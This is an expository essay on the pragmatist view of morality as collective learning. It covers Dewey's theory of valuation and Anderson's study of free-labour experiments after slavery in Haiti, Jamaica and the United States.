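# Morality as collective learning: the pragmatist account of social experiments, protest and moral progress

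## What it means for a society to learn about morality

Pragmatist accounts of morality treat a society's norms as answers to problems of living together. People live under a norm, find out what it does to them, and change it when it works badly. Much of the evidence against a bad norm comes from the people it harms, because they know things about it that nobody else is in a position to know. On this view, a society can learn about right and wrong much as it learns about disease or farming, by trying things and observing the results. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) gave the account its classic form. Elizabeth Anderson of the University of Michigan and Philip Kitcher of Columbia University have since developed it, and both use the abolition of slavery as a central case.

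### Basic terms

Pragmatism is the philosophical tradition that judges ideas by what follows from acting on them. It is also committed to fallibilism, the view that any belief, however well grounded, may prove wrong and should stay open to correction. Kidder (2019), in *Resisting Empathy Bias with Pragmatist Ethics*, counts fallibilism among the distinctive commitments of pragmatism, together with democracy and a rejection of moral absolutes. Fallibilism is a weaker position than scepticism. A fallibilist can be sure that slavery is wrong and act on that belief without hesitation, granting only that no belief is exempt from re-examination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey had two reasons for holding even well-tested moral judgments provisionally. The first is that circumstances change, and conduct that once had good results can start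 to have bad ones. The second is that nobody knows the results of untried arrangements, and some may be better than any now in use.

A norm is a rule or expectation that people in a society hold one another to. Some norms are laws, but most are unwritten. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson explains that by norms she means the expectations people actually enforce, not an abstract set of principles. This distinction matters for the whole account because enforced rules affect people, and an inquirer can look for those effects. Norms can also outlive their reasons. The encyclopedia's entry on Dewey gives the example of a people who stop eating a food because a natural disaster followed a meal of it and they concluded that the gods were angry. Their descendants may keep avoiding the food long after everyone has forgotten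 why.

Moral inquiry means finding out, individually or collectively, which norms to live by. Pragmatists use the term more broadly than most philosophers because they count conduct as well as discussion. Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* describes progressive social movements, from nineteenth-century abolitionism to Black Lives Matter, as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action. Anderson restricts her work to one part of morality, what people owe to each other. She is a contractualist about this part, which means she thinks the principles of right and wrong are those everybody could in principle agree to, or in her phrase "what we can will together". On this view, whether people can live with a principle is partly an empirical question.

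Moral progress is a change of norms or conduct for the better, though people disagree about what makes a change better. In the nineteenth century, the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus, and most people now regard this change as a case of learning. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how anyone can know that it was learning without assuming that today's beliefs are right.

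### The learning cycle

The process pragmatists describe has five steps, drawn from Dewey's account of how people reflect when habits go wrong and Anderson's account of resistance.

1. A norm is in force. People hold one another to it, and those who break it pay some price.
2. Some of the people who live under it feel harm, often before they can say what is wrong.
3. They complain, or they resist by refusing, evading, leaving or protesting.
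4. The group changes its practice, perhaps only for a time or in one place.
5. The people who live with the new practice judge the result, and fresh complaints start the process again.

Suppose that a firm of thirty people expects its staff to answer messages at night. The norm began after a customer in another time zone lost a day's work because nobody replied. It isn't in any contract, but managers praise quick replies and pass over slow repliers for promotion, so the norm is in force.

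The rule harms junior employees more than managers, because a manager who writes at eleven at night has at least chosen the moment. One employee lies awake listening for the phone, even on nights when no message comes. For months she blames her own nerves rather than the rule. When she tells her manager, he sympathises but does nothing. Then she compares notes with colleagues, and eight of them stop answering after nine. The managers, who had taken the steady replies as a sign that nobody minded, learn from the refusal that people do.

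The firm tries a two-month rota in which one person is on call each night for extra pay and the others may switch off their phones. Customers with urgent questions still get answers, and most of the staff sleep better. But whoever is on call when the firm releases a new product has a dreadful week, and a father who used to message colleagues after his children were in bed finds that they now resent it. The managers discover that most of the night messages came from work that one team handed to another late in the afternoon. They move the handover to noon and keep a smaller rota.

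The discovery about the handover fits what Dewey expected. A group seldom describes its problem correctly at first, and a remedy that half fails can reveal the mistake, just as a doctor may reconsider a diagnosis when the treatment does not work. Dewey also treated new regrets, complaints and disapprovals as evidence against a norm, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some regrets come from old habits that are slow to change, and some complaints are unreasonable. A manager who dislikes the rota may have spotted a real danger to customers or may only miss a convenience. The firm can find out by watching whether customers leave.

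The cycle can also stall before anyone has learned anything. Kitcher (2022), in *A method for moral progress*, distinguishes two ways this happens. In problems of exclusion, people complain and others ignore them, as the manager at first ignored the employee. In problems of false consciousness, the people who suffer under a norm have absorbed their society's judgments and do not protest. The employee had a mild form of this while she blamed her nerves, and a firm that waited for complaints would have heard nothing from her. This is why Kitcher wants societies to listen to complaints and also to review systematically the ideals and self-conceptions they offer different groups.

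The five steps don't guarantee improvement. If the eight who stopped answering had been the hardest to replace, they might have won a rota that pushed the night work onto the cleaners, and been satisfied with it. Whether the process leads to improvement therefore depends a good deal on who takes part in the last step. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, claims only that groups are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when all affected parties can help construct and interpret a trial.

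### Two rival methods

Many philosophers have hoped to discover moral principles a priori, that is, without relying on experience, and have taken these principles to hold in every possible world. On this approach, the philosopher proposes a principle, imagines a case to which it applies, and consults her intuition, meaning her considered sense of what would be right in that case. If the principle and the intuition conflict, that counts against the principle. The case can be as strange as she likes, because the principle is supposed to hold in every possible world. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known paper on abortion, for example, people grow from seeds that drift in through windows and take root in carpets. A householder who does not want children has put up screens, but a seed gets in through a tiny tear in one of them. Thomson asks whether the householder may remove it.

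Anderson raises several objections to this method, some stronger than others. She doubts that anyone knows what morality would require of creatures whose whole society would be so unlike ours. A defender of Thomson can answer that the story is meant to isolate one question, whether a person who took reasonable precautions is still responsible for what happens, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause. It isn't meant to guide life among such creatures. Anderson's argument about deliberation is harder to answer. She says that to have an intuition about an imagined case is to simulate a decision by picturing an action and its consequences and noting one's response. People often regret real decisions even when they deliberated carefully and had all the information. A simulated decision about a situation that nobody expects to face is less serious than a real one, and so deserves less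 trust. She adds that philosophers are a small and unrepresentative group, which leaves them badly placed to know what other people can accept.

Putnam, another pragmatist, complains in *How Not to Solve Ethical Problems* (1983) that a priori arguments with ethical conclusions always prove too much, as if one had asked for a subway token and received a ticket for an interplanetary flight. Pragmatists can still use principles and imagination. Anderson allows intuitions some role, and Dewey thought that argument could make a moral judgment plausible as a hypothesis, which people must then test by living with it. Hugh LaFollette's *Pragmatic Ethics* treats moral criteria as tools for picking out features of an action worth considering, and better tools may replace them. In the firm, "respect people's free time" is a useful tool of this kind, but nobody could have learned about the handover from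 it.

The other rival is reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, named and developed it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. One begins with considered judgments, those made under conditions that favour getting the answer right, then looks for principles that would account for them, and may revise either when they conflict. In the narrow form, the principles organise the initial judgments and leave them largely unchanged. In the wide form, which Rawls favoured, one also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from psychology or economics, and may revise any judgment.

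A thoughtful manager could apply this to the night messages just by thinking about them. She is confident that the firm may wake an engineer when a customer's system has failed, and equally confident that it may not wake him over the wording of a slide. She tries the principle that only emergencies justify a call. Then she thinks of an employee who agreed to night work for higher pay, and amends the principle to allow for consent. The result is sensible, and it doesn't depend on a priori certainty, because she can still revise any part of it. In this respect, reflective equilibrium is similar to pragmatism.

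They differ over what counts as evidence. Rawls wanted to exclude judgments that people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain or lose by the answer. This is a reasonable precaution against self-serving bias, but it excludes the sleepless employee's judgment on every one of these grounds, and she is the person who knows what the rule does. A defender can reply that the manager should treat the employee's distress as a relevant fact, even if she discounts the employee's judgment. That reply works only if the manager knows about the distress, and nothing in the method requires her to look for it.

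Critics also charge that the method leaves people's prejudices in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), who found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the wide form reply that the deliberator can include such findings in her background theory and correct for them. They answer most criticisms this way, which led Peter Singer to call the method "close to vacuous". Some practitioners also consult other people. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response.

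Changes like these narrow the gap but do not close it. The encyclopedia's entry lists Anderson's pragmatism among the methods that are incompatible with reflective equilibrium. One reason is that T. M. Scanlon, one of the main defenders of reflective equilibrium, holds that no class of judgments may receive special standing before reflection begins. Anderson does give special standing in advance to conclusions that people reach after taking steps against the biases of power. She compares these steps to blinding in a drug trial, which makes a result more reliable but not certain. The two methods also end at different points. In reflective equilibrium, the manager at her desk has finished, for the time being, when her principles and judgments agree, but a pragmatist would say that she now has a proposal and should try it on the staff.

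### What the main authors add

Dewey adds that a value judgment is a kind of prediction, which people test by acting on it and seeing whether they value the results. Anderson argues that people who impose norms on others tend to misjudge those norms, and that disruptive resistance by those subject to them can correct errors that argument fails to correct. Kitcher describes morality as a "social technology" that human beings invented to extend their limited responsiveness to one another, and proposes improving it through conversation among everyone affected. Cheryl Misak, a Canadian philosopher in the tradition of pragmatism's founder, Charles Peirce, argues that anyone who holds a moral belief is aiming at truth, and must therefore heed the experience of everyone whose life might provide evidence against that belief.

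Pragmatists disagree about what makes the outcome of moral inquiry correct. For Dewey, a judgment succeeds if it solves the problem people face better than the alternatives they have imagined or tried; he recognised no standard outside practice. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, looks at how people arrived at a new norm. If they did so by reducing their biases or by experiments in living, which are changes in social practice that show what life under a different norm is like, that is reason to believe the new norm is better. Kitcher describes progress as moving away from a bad situation rather than towards a known destination. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he rejects what he calls the Discovery View, on which progress consists in finding moral truths that exist independently of human minds.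 Misak keeps the word "truth" but explains it without such independent facts. For her, a true belief is one that would stand up to all further experience and argument. Some philosophers doubt that moral claims can be true in any clear sense, and Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* presents Diana Heney's *Toward a Pragmatist Metaethics* as a recent attempt to answer that doubt from within the pragmatist tradition.

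Another question, which arises for all these positions, is whether following a good method is itself moral progress or only a means to it. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines this question using Kitcher's theory as a test case. The answer matters when a good method has a bad outcome. Suppose that the firm consulted everyone, tried the rota, heard no complaints worth acting on, and learned ten years later that the on-call weeks had damaged people's hearts. If following a good method is itself progress, the firm made progress when it consulted its staff, despite the later harm. Otherwise, it used a good means that failed. Dewey could say that the staff had good grounds for their judgment and now have grounds to change it. On Misak's account, their belief that the rota was acceptable was false from the start.

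## Dewey's account of how value judgments are tested

Dewey's answer about the rota is based on his theory of value judgments. He set out the psychology in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), his views on right and virtue in the 1932 edition of the *Ethics* that he wrote with James Tufts, and the logic of value judgments in the short *Theory of Valuation* (1939). His examples usually concern one person with a practical difficulty, which makes the steps easier to follow than they are in a whole society.

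### Impulse, habit and the problematic situation

In Dewey's psychology, people begin with impulses, tendencies to move towards some things and away from others without any idea of a result. A hungry newborn cries, but not in order to be fed. Once the infant has noticed that crying brings food, it can cry for that purpose, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it acts on a desire for the first time. The desires it later forms depend heavily on how other people respond to it. Small children are constantly in motion for no particular purpose, which Dewey took as evidence against the more familiar view that people start with desires, act to make up some lack and then come to rest. Impulses matter for ethics because they have no fixed goals, so upbringing and experience can direct them to new ones.

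Habits are acquired dispositions that channel impulses, and most adult conduct depends on them. Jennifer Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, gives the example of a parent who always puts her daughter to bed at eight. When she notices the time, she acts, and nobody needs to suppose that she also has a separate desire to do so. Habits save attention, but they keep operating when circumstances have changed, and willpower alone seldom alters them. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey attributes the persistence of war to "the inertness of established habit", rather than to an unalterable human nature, as conservatives did.

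People start to reflect when something blocks a habit. The usual means may be missing, changed circumstances may stop the habit from working, or people with different customs may get in one another's way. Dewey called this a problematic situation. At first people feel only unease, and they have to work out what is wrong.

Suppose a mathematics teacher reads out her class's test marks from highest to lowest, as her own teachers did, and has never thought about it. Then two pupils near the bottom of the list begin to miss school on the days when she gives back tests. Reading the list now makes her uneasy, but she doesn't yet know whether the cause is the pupils, their families or the marks.

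*Human Nature and Conduct* describes deliberation as "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of the things a person might do. The teacher pictures herself reading the list while the two pupils stare at their desks, then handing the papers back face down, and then giving up tests altogether. Each picture attracts or repels her. Rehearsal lets her abandon an act that she could not take back once she had done it. Dewey thought that people in her position are trying to "resolve entanglements in existing activity", and that they stop when they find a course that lets them go on. He rejected the view, which he attributed to utilitarians, that they add up profit and loss. The teacher starts with too many competing preferences, and choosing means forming a single preference out of them.

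She can still choose badly. One prospect, such as the pleasure of standing up to a difficult parent, may crowd everything else out of her imagination, and Dewey called a choice made in that state unreasonable. A reasonable choice takes account of all the competing tendencies. "More 'passions,' not fewer, is the answer", he wrote, because sympathy can check hatred, and caution can stop sympathy from turning into interference.

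### Prizing, appraising and the test

Dewey distinguished two senses of valuing, prizing and appraising. Prizing a thing is liking it, cherishing it or going after it. Appraising is judging whether it should be valued. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream prizes it, and a child who says "I like ice cream" reports that she prizes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither has made a value judgment, because neither has asked whether ice cream is worth wanting. An adult who gets a stomach ache after eating it has a reason to ask. People's conduct shows what they prize more reliably than their words do. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, quotes Dewey's remark that the care people take over the means to an end measures how much they value it, whatever they say about it.

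According to Welchman, Dewey rejected the view that values are just feelings because people disagree about values, criticise them, and are sometimes unsure of their own. None of this would be possible if feelings simply gave people their values. Dewey said tastes are "the one thing worth disputing about". Philosophers such as A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson, who held that moral statements express attitudes, can explain some disputes as clashes of attitude, but they have more trouble explaining how someone can be unsure whether she likes her job.

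The teacher prizes plain speaking and hard work, and reading out the marks has served both. She begins to appraise the practice only when the absences trouble her. Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* describes this as the usual order: "Valuation takes place only when there is something the matter" (quoted in Eames, 1961, *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*).

Her answer will have a conditional form. For Dewey, a value judgment claims that if someone acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow, and people would value them. "It would be better to return the marks privately" then becomes:

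*If I return the marks privately, the two pupils will come to school and the class will work as hard as before, and I shall value that result.*

The teacher's judgment contains two predictions. The first is about cause and effect, and a psychologist could investigate it. The second is about how she will respond to the actual result, rather than the one she imagined. She tests both by returning the marks privately for a term.

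The trial can fail in several ways. If the pupils stay away, she was wrong about why they were absent. If they come back but the class stops working, she foresaw one effect and missed another. Or everything may happen as she predicted and she may still dislike the result, perhaps because the lessons have lost an excitement she had never noticed enjoying. In that case her value judgment was mistaken even though her beliefs about causes were correct, and argument beforehand could not have ruled this out.

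Suppose that the trial goes well. The two pupils return, the class works as hard as before, and several pupils come to her after the lesson to ask what they got wrong, which none of them did when the marks were public. She had wanted the class to work hard. She now wants pupils to find out what they have misunderstood, and she sees the marks as a means to that. Dewey reserved the word "desire" for a considered aim like this one, which unites prizing and appraising. She could not have formed it just by thinking, because the pupils' questions surprised her. Dewey valued acting on a judgment partly because the trial can reveal something worth wanting that nobody had thought of.

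Eames finds a gap in this account where prizing turns into appraising. Dewey sometimes wrote that enjoyment "passes insensibly" into appraisal, and elsewhere that a felt shock sets off appraisal. In 1949 he conceded that he had separated prizing and appraising too sharply, and said that they were phases of one development. Eames thinks that if they differ in kind, Dewey has to explain how the value reached through inquiry relates to the liking that came before it, and that if they differ only in degree, he risks reducing everything to either immediate feeling or thought.

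This dilemma is probably too strict. Musical training shapes what a listener enjoys, but a new piece can still disappoint her. The test needs only this much independence between judgment and response. A more practical worry remains, which is that a teacher who has defended private marks to her colleagues all term may value the result partly because she defended it. If her own satisfaction were the only evidence, she could not find this out.

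### Judging means and ends together

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey describes ends as "turning points in activity", though people usually think of them as the points where action stops. A sailor who reaches the harbour he was heading for starts doing something else. An "end-in-view", in Dewey's terms, is a foreseen result that guides what a person is doing now. He thought that such ends grow out of activity. People threw things and shot arrows before they had targets, and they made targets because aiming improved the shooting.

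So nobody can settle what an end is worth before finding out what reaching it would take. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log to cross on, but it is narrow at one end and her balance is poor. Once she understands what crossing would involve, she no longer thinks the lake is worth the trip. If she had treated reaching the lake as a fixed goal and asked only how to get there, she might have broken her leg.

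The ditch makes the lake too expensive, but a means can also change a person's view of what the end was. Suppose that the teacher envies a colleague whose class has the best average in the school, then learns that he gets it by advising weak pupils to drop mathematics. This discredits the end itself, because she now knows that the average does not show that he taught anyone well.

Critics object that Dewey overstates the connection between means and ends, because some means do not affect the end. They are right that painful dentistry doesn't make healthy teeth any less healthy, and the walker may still think the lake beautiful. But a theory of judgments that guide action needs only the weaker claim that the drawbacks of the means matter in deciding whether to pursue an end. Dewey also held that people prize a thing less when they learn that it requires too much sacrifice. Many do, but a person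 can still long for something she was right to give up.

Dewey accepted the maxim that the end justifies the means in the sense that only results can justify or condemn a means, but he insisted on counting all the results. Even if a lie saved a man's soul, he wrote, it would still damage trust as lies usually do. He compared looking only at the result one wants to holding a finger close to the eye and concluding that it is larger than the mountain behind it. In 1938 he made a similar criticism of Leon Trotsky, whose end was the liberation of mankind. Dewey objected that Trotsky had deduced the class struggle as the means from a supposed law of history instead of comparing the means likely to achieve that end. Dewey was harder still on people who judge conduct by motives alone. In his view, they too single out one result, the feeling of meaning well, and take no responsibility for the others.

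### Three sources of moral evidence

Welchman reports that by the 1930s Dewey had concluded that good, right and virtue are independent of one another. Each has its own source of evidence, and people can observe all three.

Evidence about the good comes from a person's own considered desires, such as the teacher's new wish for pupils to find out what they have misunderstood. Dewey added that she should ask whether she could approve of someone with that desire.

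Evidence about what is right comes from the claims other people make. Many of these claims arise from shared practices, whose rules settle what participants owe each other. A pupil, for example, is entitled to a fair mark whether or not the teacher likes giving it. Dewey did not think such claims could be reduced to the good of society as a whole. Anyone who proposes an account of society's good must persuade each person that it leaves a reasonable place for her claims, so the account already relies on an idea of what is right.

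Evidence about virtue comes from the approval and blame of observers. People admire courage and despise cruelty immediately, before working out their effects, and sometimes admire a trait that gets in the way of everything else they want. Admiration is also a weaker motive than desire. Welchman says she can admire Edmund Hillary's courage without any inclination to imitate him.

These sources can conflict. The teacher might most enjoy working with her strongest pupils, while the weak ones have a claim on her time and her colleagues admire teachers who are tough on everyone. Dewey offers no formula for such cases. He answered the complaint that this leaves people without clear guidance by saying that moral problems exist precisely because people have to fit these elements together as best they can. That seems true to experience, but two careful people may weigh the same evidence differently,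 and Dewey can only advise them to try both courses, without saying which of them has made a mistake.

For Dewey, moral principles help people notice evidence they might have overlooked. The Golden Rule, for example, reminds the teacher to consider the marks from a pupil's point of view. But a principle generalises from past cases, so it can fail when a new case is different enough. Suppose she adopts the principle that teachers should return marks privately. A term later, the girl who used to come top complains that the others respected her only for mathematics, and that now nobody knows she is good at it.

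The girl's complaint counts against the principle, because the teacher expected that all the pupils could accept private marks. It isn't conclusive, because the girl may be wrong about what she has lost or what the others owe her. A surprising laboratory reading is inconclusive in the same way, since either the theory or the instrument may be at fault. The teacher can find out more by asking the girl to explain a solution at the board. If that satisfies her, she was missing recognition, and the teacher can keep the principle and add to it. If only hearing the low marks read out will satisfy her, she wants her classmates humiliated, and they have a legitimate objection to that. The teacher's power over the girl also makes the teacher a poor judge of which complaints are unreasonable, as Dewey recognised.

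### Does the theory need a final end?

The standard objection to Dewey is that he explains only why things are good as means. Private marks are good because they lead to learning, and learning is good because it leads to something else. Unless something is good in itself, this chain either never ends or ends in whatever people happen to want. If it ends in what they want, reason can only tell them how to get it, which is the position usually attributed to David Hume.

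Dewey replied that each deliberation does stop, though not always at the same place. At some point judgment reaches what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". While the teacher thinks about the marks, she relies on her concern for the two pupils and does not question it. She might question it another time, for instance if she began to suspect that she was protecting them from every difficulty. Similarly, scientists rely on a thermometer while testing a theory and can test the thermometer another time. The problem that prompted the deliberation also limits it. Once the teacher has dealt with the absences, she does not need to trace the value of schooling back to a supreme good.

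Dewey also accepted that people value things for their own sake. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he writes that pupils should at some time appreciate arithmetic, as much as poetry, "on its own account", and that a pupil who has never enjoyed arithmetic will be worse at using it. McDonald concludes that Dewey refined but never abandoned the idea of intrinsic value. Dewey allowed general ends such as health, but held that people arrive at them by induction, as they do with health from many experiences of illness and recovery, and that no general end overrides everything else.

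This answers the worry about an endless chain. It deals less well with attitudes that seem bad whatever they lead to. Someone who laughs at the victims of an earthquake does them no further harm, but most people still think the laughter despicable. Dewey could say that pleasure in suffering tends to produce cruelty, that each indulgence strengthens the trait, and that people are therefore right to hate it on sight. But many would say such pleasure would be bad even in a person who could never act on it. Dewey denied that anyone can sensibly appraise a trait apart from its typical consequences, so readers who are sure that they can will find his answer incomplete.

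### Desired and desirable

Dewey knew that people desire many things they should not. "The fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability", he wrote in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), in a passage that Eames quotes. For Dewey, the desirable is what a person still wants after inquiring into the conditions and consequences of wanting it.

The American philosopher Morton White argued in 1949 that Dewey's account does not show how facts can establish obligations. He took Dewey to be treating the desirable like a colour. A thing is really red, and doesn't just look red at the moment, if it looks red under normal conditions. Similarly, a thing is really desirable if people desire it under the right conditions, which include knowing its causes and effects. But nobody infers that a tomato *ought* to look red from the fact that it looks red in daylight. White argued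 that what people would desire under certain conditions is likewise only a further fact about their desires, and does not show that they ought to desire it.

Sidney Hook, a former student of Dewey's, replied that White had left out the situation in which people make such judgments. Usually nobody has to decide how a tomato should look, so "it is red" guides no choice. Someone who asks what is desirable is trying to decide what to do, and has found that her present desires conflict or lead to trouble. A conclusion about what she would want after inquiry answers her question, and so guides her choice.

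Hook explains how a factual finding can work as advice. But someone might accept the finding and still ask why she should follow her better-informed desires, especially if she suspects they are selfish. Dewey has a fuller reply than White's version of him suggests, because informed desires are only one of his three sources, and other people's claims can count against them. But claims and disapprovals are also facts about people, so White could repeat his objection. Dewey's remaining answer is that her doubt must be about something in particular, such as whom she might be harming, and that she can investigate it. Whether this is enough depends on whether "ought" has an authority that no inquiry into people's desires, claims and approvals could supply. Dewey thought it had no such authority, but his theory of testing does not independently prove this.

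### What counts as satisfactory

Dewey tests value judgments by whether acting on them turns an unsatisfactory situation into a satisfactory one. *John Dewey's View of Situations, Problems, Means and Ends*, which applies his theory to medical encounters, calls the theory illuminating but concedes that these terms remain hard to clarify despite his explanations. This vagueness could do harm. For example, if the teacher had gone on reading out the marks and punished absences, the pupils would have come to school, nobody would have dared to complain, and she might have called the result satisfactory.

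Part of Dewey's reply is that satisfaction is necessary for value but does not guarantee it. McDonald gives the example of sweets, which satisfy a child but may also rot her teeth. People have to examine what an enjoyment leads to before they can count it as a value. Another part of the reply is that the "present situation", as Welchman points out, includes everything a person is currently engaged in, including projects that last for years. The teacher is trying to get two children into a classroom this week, but she is also trying to teach them mathematics, and frightened pupils learn little.

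Welchman suggests that a Deweyan could go further and name some conditions for faring well in any culture. People need to avoid threats to their lives, their capacities, the resources they depend on and their ability to cooperate, in ways that leave room for their habits and interests. These conditions are Welchman's own, since Dewey proposed no normative theory. They would rule out some arrangements but would seldom determine which of the remaining ones to choose.

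The harder difficulty is that people in the same situation describe the problem differently. The teacher's problem was that two pupils were missing, while the pupils' was that thirty classmates heard their marks. Punishment would have solved her problem and made theirs worse, and if she alone had judged the trial, she would have counted it a success. Dewey therefore wanted people to rethink principles in public and draw on the experience of everyone affected, which requires trials that whole groups live through and judge.

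## Changes in social practice as tests of moral norms

A society tests a norm in roughly the way the teacher tested private marks. Someone predicts what will happen if people live by a different norm, and enough people change their behavior for the results to show. But the teacher made the prediction and judged the outcome herself, whereas in a society the people who make the predictions, live with the results and judge them often belong to different groups with opposed interests, and they may not even agree about what they were testing.

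Anderson's main case is the change from slavery to free labour. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, she examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States settled new terms of work after abolition. She asks what people at the time thought these trials were testing, and argues that freed people's disputes over the terms did much to shape others' understanding of freedom. People at the time also used the word "experiment", as when the Westminster Review, a London quarterly, called British emancipation a "great philanthropic experiment" in 1853.

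### What people expected of free labour

Defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would stop working once they had enough to eat. In *Democratic Experiments*, the philosopher Michael Fuerstein summarises Anderson's point, from her 2014 Lindley lecture, that this prediction depended largely on the belief that Black people were naturally lazy and cared for little beyond subsistence.

Many opponents of slavery had similar doubts. In March 1862 *The Atlantic Monthly* wrote that anyone judging beforehand would expect emancipation to fail economically, because slavery had left enslaved people "timid, childish, and dependent". British abolitionists wanted sugar exports to continue. According to *Emancipation to Indenture*, they considered an English arrangement of landlords, tenant farmers and wage labourers, but chose to keep the plantations. Their leaders conceded that vagrancy laws and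 police would be needed to make freed people work regularly for wages. British officials saw Haiti as a warning of what might happen otherwise.

These expectations combined the prediction that freed people would not work beyond their immediate needs with the prediction that the plantations would decline. A family that leaves the plantation and works hard on its own land disproves the first prediction and helps to confirm the second. Much of the later argument about emancipation went wrong because people took the decline of the plantations as proof that freed people were lazy.

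### Haiti

Before the revolution that began in 1791, Haiti was the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where about half a million enslaved people worked. The New York Review of Books reports that by 1789 the colony supplied roughly half of the world's coffee and exported almost as much sugar as Jamaica, Cuba and Brazil combined.

Toussaint Louverture, a formerly enslaved general, governed the colony by 1801. His constitution of that year abolished slavery for ever, but he believed the colony could not pay for its defence without export crops. He therefore kept field workers on the plantations under military discipline and gave them a share of the crop. Several later rulers tried similar systems, including President Jean-Pierre Boyer, whose 1826 Rural Code again bound workers to the land.

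Most field workers wanted land of their own and no overseer. *The Rise of the Haitian Peasantry* (2014), which summarises research by the historian Johnhenry Gonzalez, describes people burning plantations and fleeing to the hills and forests. By the time Boyer lost power in 1843, the state had given up hope of exporting sugar. Families grew food for themselves and coffee to sell, since coffee, unlike sugar, does not require an expensive mill or a large gang of workers.

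Free labour failed in Haiti if the aim was to keep up sugar exports, but the field workers had a different aim, and many of them achieved it. Haiti's later poverty is also weak evidence of how free people work, because war had wrecked the plantations, foreign governments had isolated the country, and from 1825 France made it pay an enormous indemnity to former property owners.

### Jamaica and the other British colonies

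On 1 August 1834 Britain abolished slavery for more than 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean, but it did not let them choose their work. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, by the historian Padraic Scanlan in EuropeNow, explains that the law turned most of the former slaves into "apprentices". The law required field workers to work unpaid for their former owners for forty and a half hours a week until 1840, and domestic and skilled workers to work unpaid until 1838. Slave owners also received £20 million in compensation, more than a third of the government's annual budget. Of the thirty-one members of Parliament who owned Caribbean plantations, twenty-nine voted for the Act.

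Supporters of apprenticeship presented it as an education. In *A Mighty Experiment*, a study of Jamaica, Griffith-Hughes (2003) explains that it was meant to turn enslaved workers into wage workers, under magistrates who took over the power to punish them. The magistrates could penalise an apprentice for "indolence", a new offence that the Act did not clearly define.

In British Guiana, on the South American mainland, the apprentices soon showed that they already understood the value of wages. EuropeNow describes the Coffee Grove plantation, where apprentices offered two hours of unpaid work a day to cover their food, houses and gardens, and said they would do the rest only for pay. On 9 August an apprentice named Damon and others raised a flag in a nearby churchyard. Hundreds joined them and refused to go back to work without wages. The Governor came with soldiers and confirmed that apprenticeship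 was the law, and the crowd went home. The Chief Justice told the defendants that they had "illegally declared and asserted and insisted that they were free", and the authorities hanged Damon.

The apprentices' demand for wages counts against the belief that they had no interest in earning more than their food, though it does not show how long they would have worked if free to choose. The officials running the trial treated the demand as a crime, when they could have treated it as a result of the trial.

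Apprenticeship collapsed in 1838, two years before field workers were due to be free. In Jamaica, planters still dominated the local government, and almost no freed people could vote. Booth (2023) writes in *A New System of Restraint* that planters used this power to pass dozens of laws in the 1830s, hoping to keep freed people dependent and at work. Planters also charged rent for the houses and gardens that people had used under slavery. Many freed people responded by buying or leasing small plots and working on the plantations only when the pay was worth it. Nobody had expected Black landholding to grow as it did. Booth argues that it gave freed people a basis for political power, and that the conflict with the planters eventually led to the Morant Bay Rebellion of 1865.

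### The United States

The American trial began during the Civil War, after Union forces captured the Sea Islands of South Carolina in 1861. Northern reformers and investors set out to show that free people would grow cotton for wages, but many of the freed people preferred to plant corn and potatoes for food.

After the war, planters insisted that Black people would work only under compulsion, and southern legislatures passed laws known as Black Codes. Mississippi's code required freed people to show written proof of employment every January, and authorities could fine those without it as vagrants and hire them out to work off the fine. Officials of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for former slaves, favoured yearly wage contracts. Freed people wanted land above all. In January 1865 General William Sherman had set aside part of the southern coast for them, but President Andrew Johnson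 returned most of it to its former owners.

Freed people without land still had some bargaining power, because planters needed their labour at harvest. They refused to work in gangs under an overseer, and many women and children left the fields or worked shorter hours. By the 1870s sharecropping had become common. A family farmed its own plot and gave the landowner a share of the crop, often half. Neither side had initially wanted this arrangement. The family gained control over its working day, but it usually had to buy supplies on credit against the next harvest, and many families never got out of debt. After white southerners overthrew Reconstruction, landlords could shape the laws on credit and crops in their own favour.

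### Whose measure of success?

Jamaica produced about half as much sugar in the 1840s as it had in the last decade of slavery. Many people concluded that emancipation had failed, and some used this conclusion to argue for keeping slavery elsewhere. In *West India Emancipation*, an essay first published anonymously in London in 1849, Carlyle mocked freed people for eating pumpkins while the sugar rotted, and wanted them forced to work. A New Orleans magazine reprinted the essay the next year. In *A Lecture on the Present Relations of Free Labor to Slave Labor*, Christy told Ohio's constitutional convention in 1850 about the "commercial failure" of emancipation in the Caribbean. That conclusion was useful to him because he was an agent of the American Colonization Society, which wanted to send free Black Americans to Africa.

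The critics were right that sugar production had fallen. In 1842 a parliamentary committee blamed the fall on the planters' difficulty in getting steady labour and the high wages they had to pay for irregular work. But the high wages and irregular work that troubled planters were an improvement for workers who had recently done the same job unpaid and under threat of flogging.

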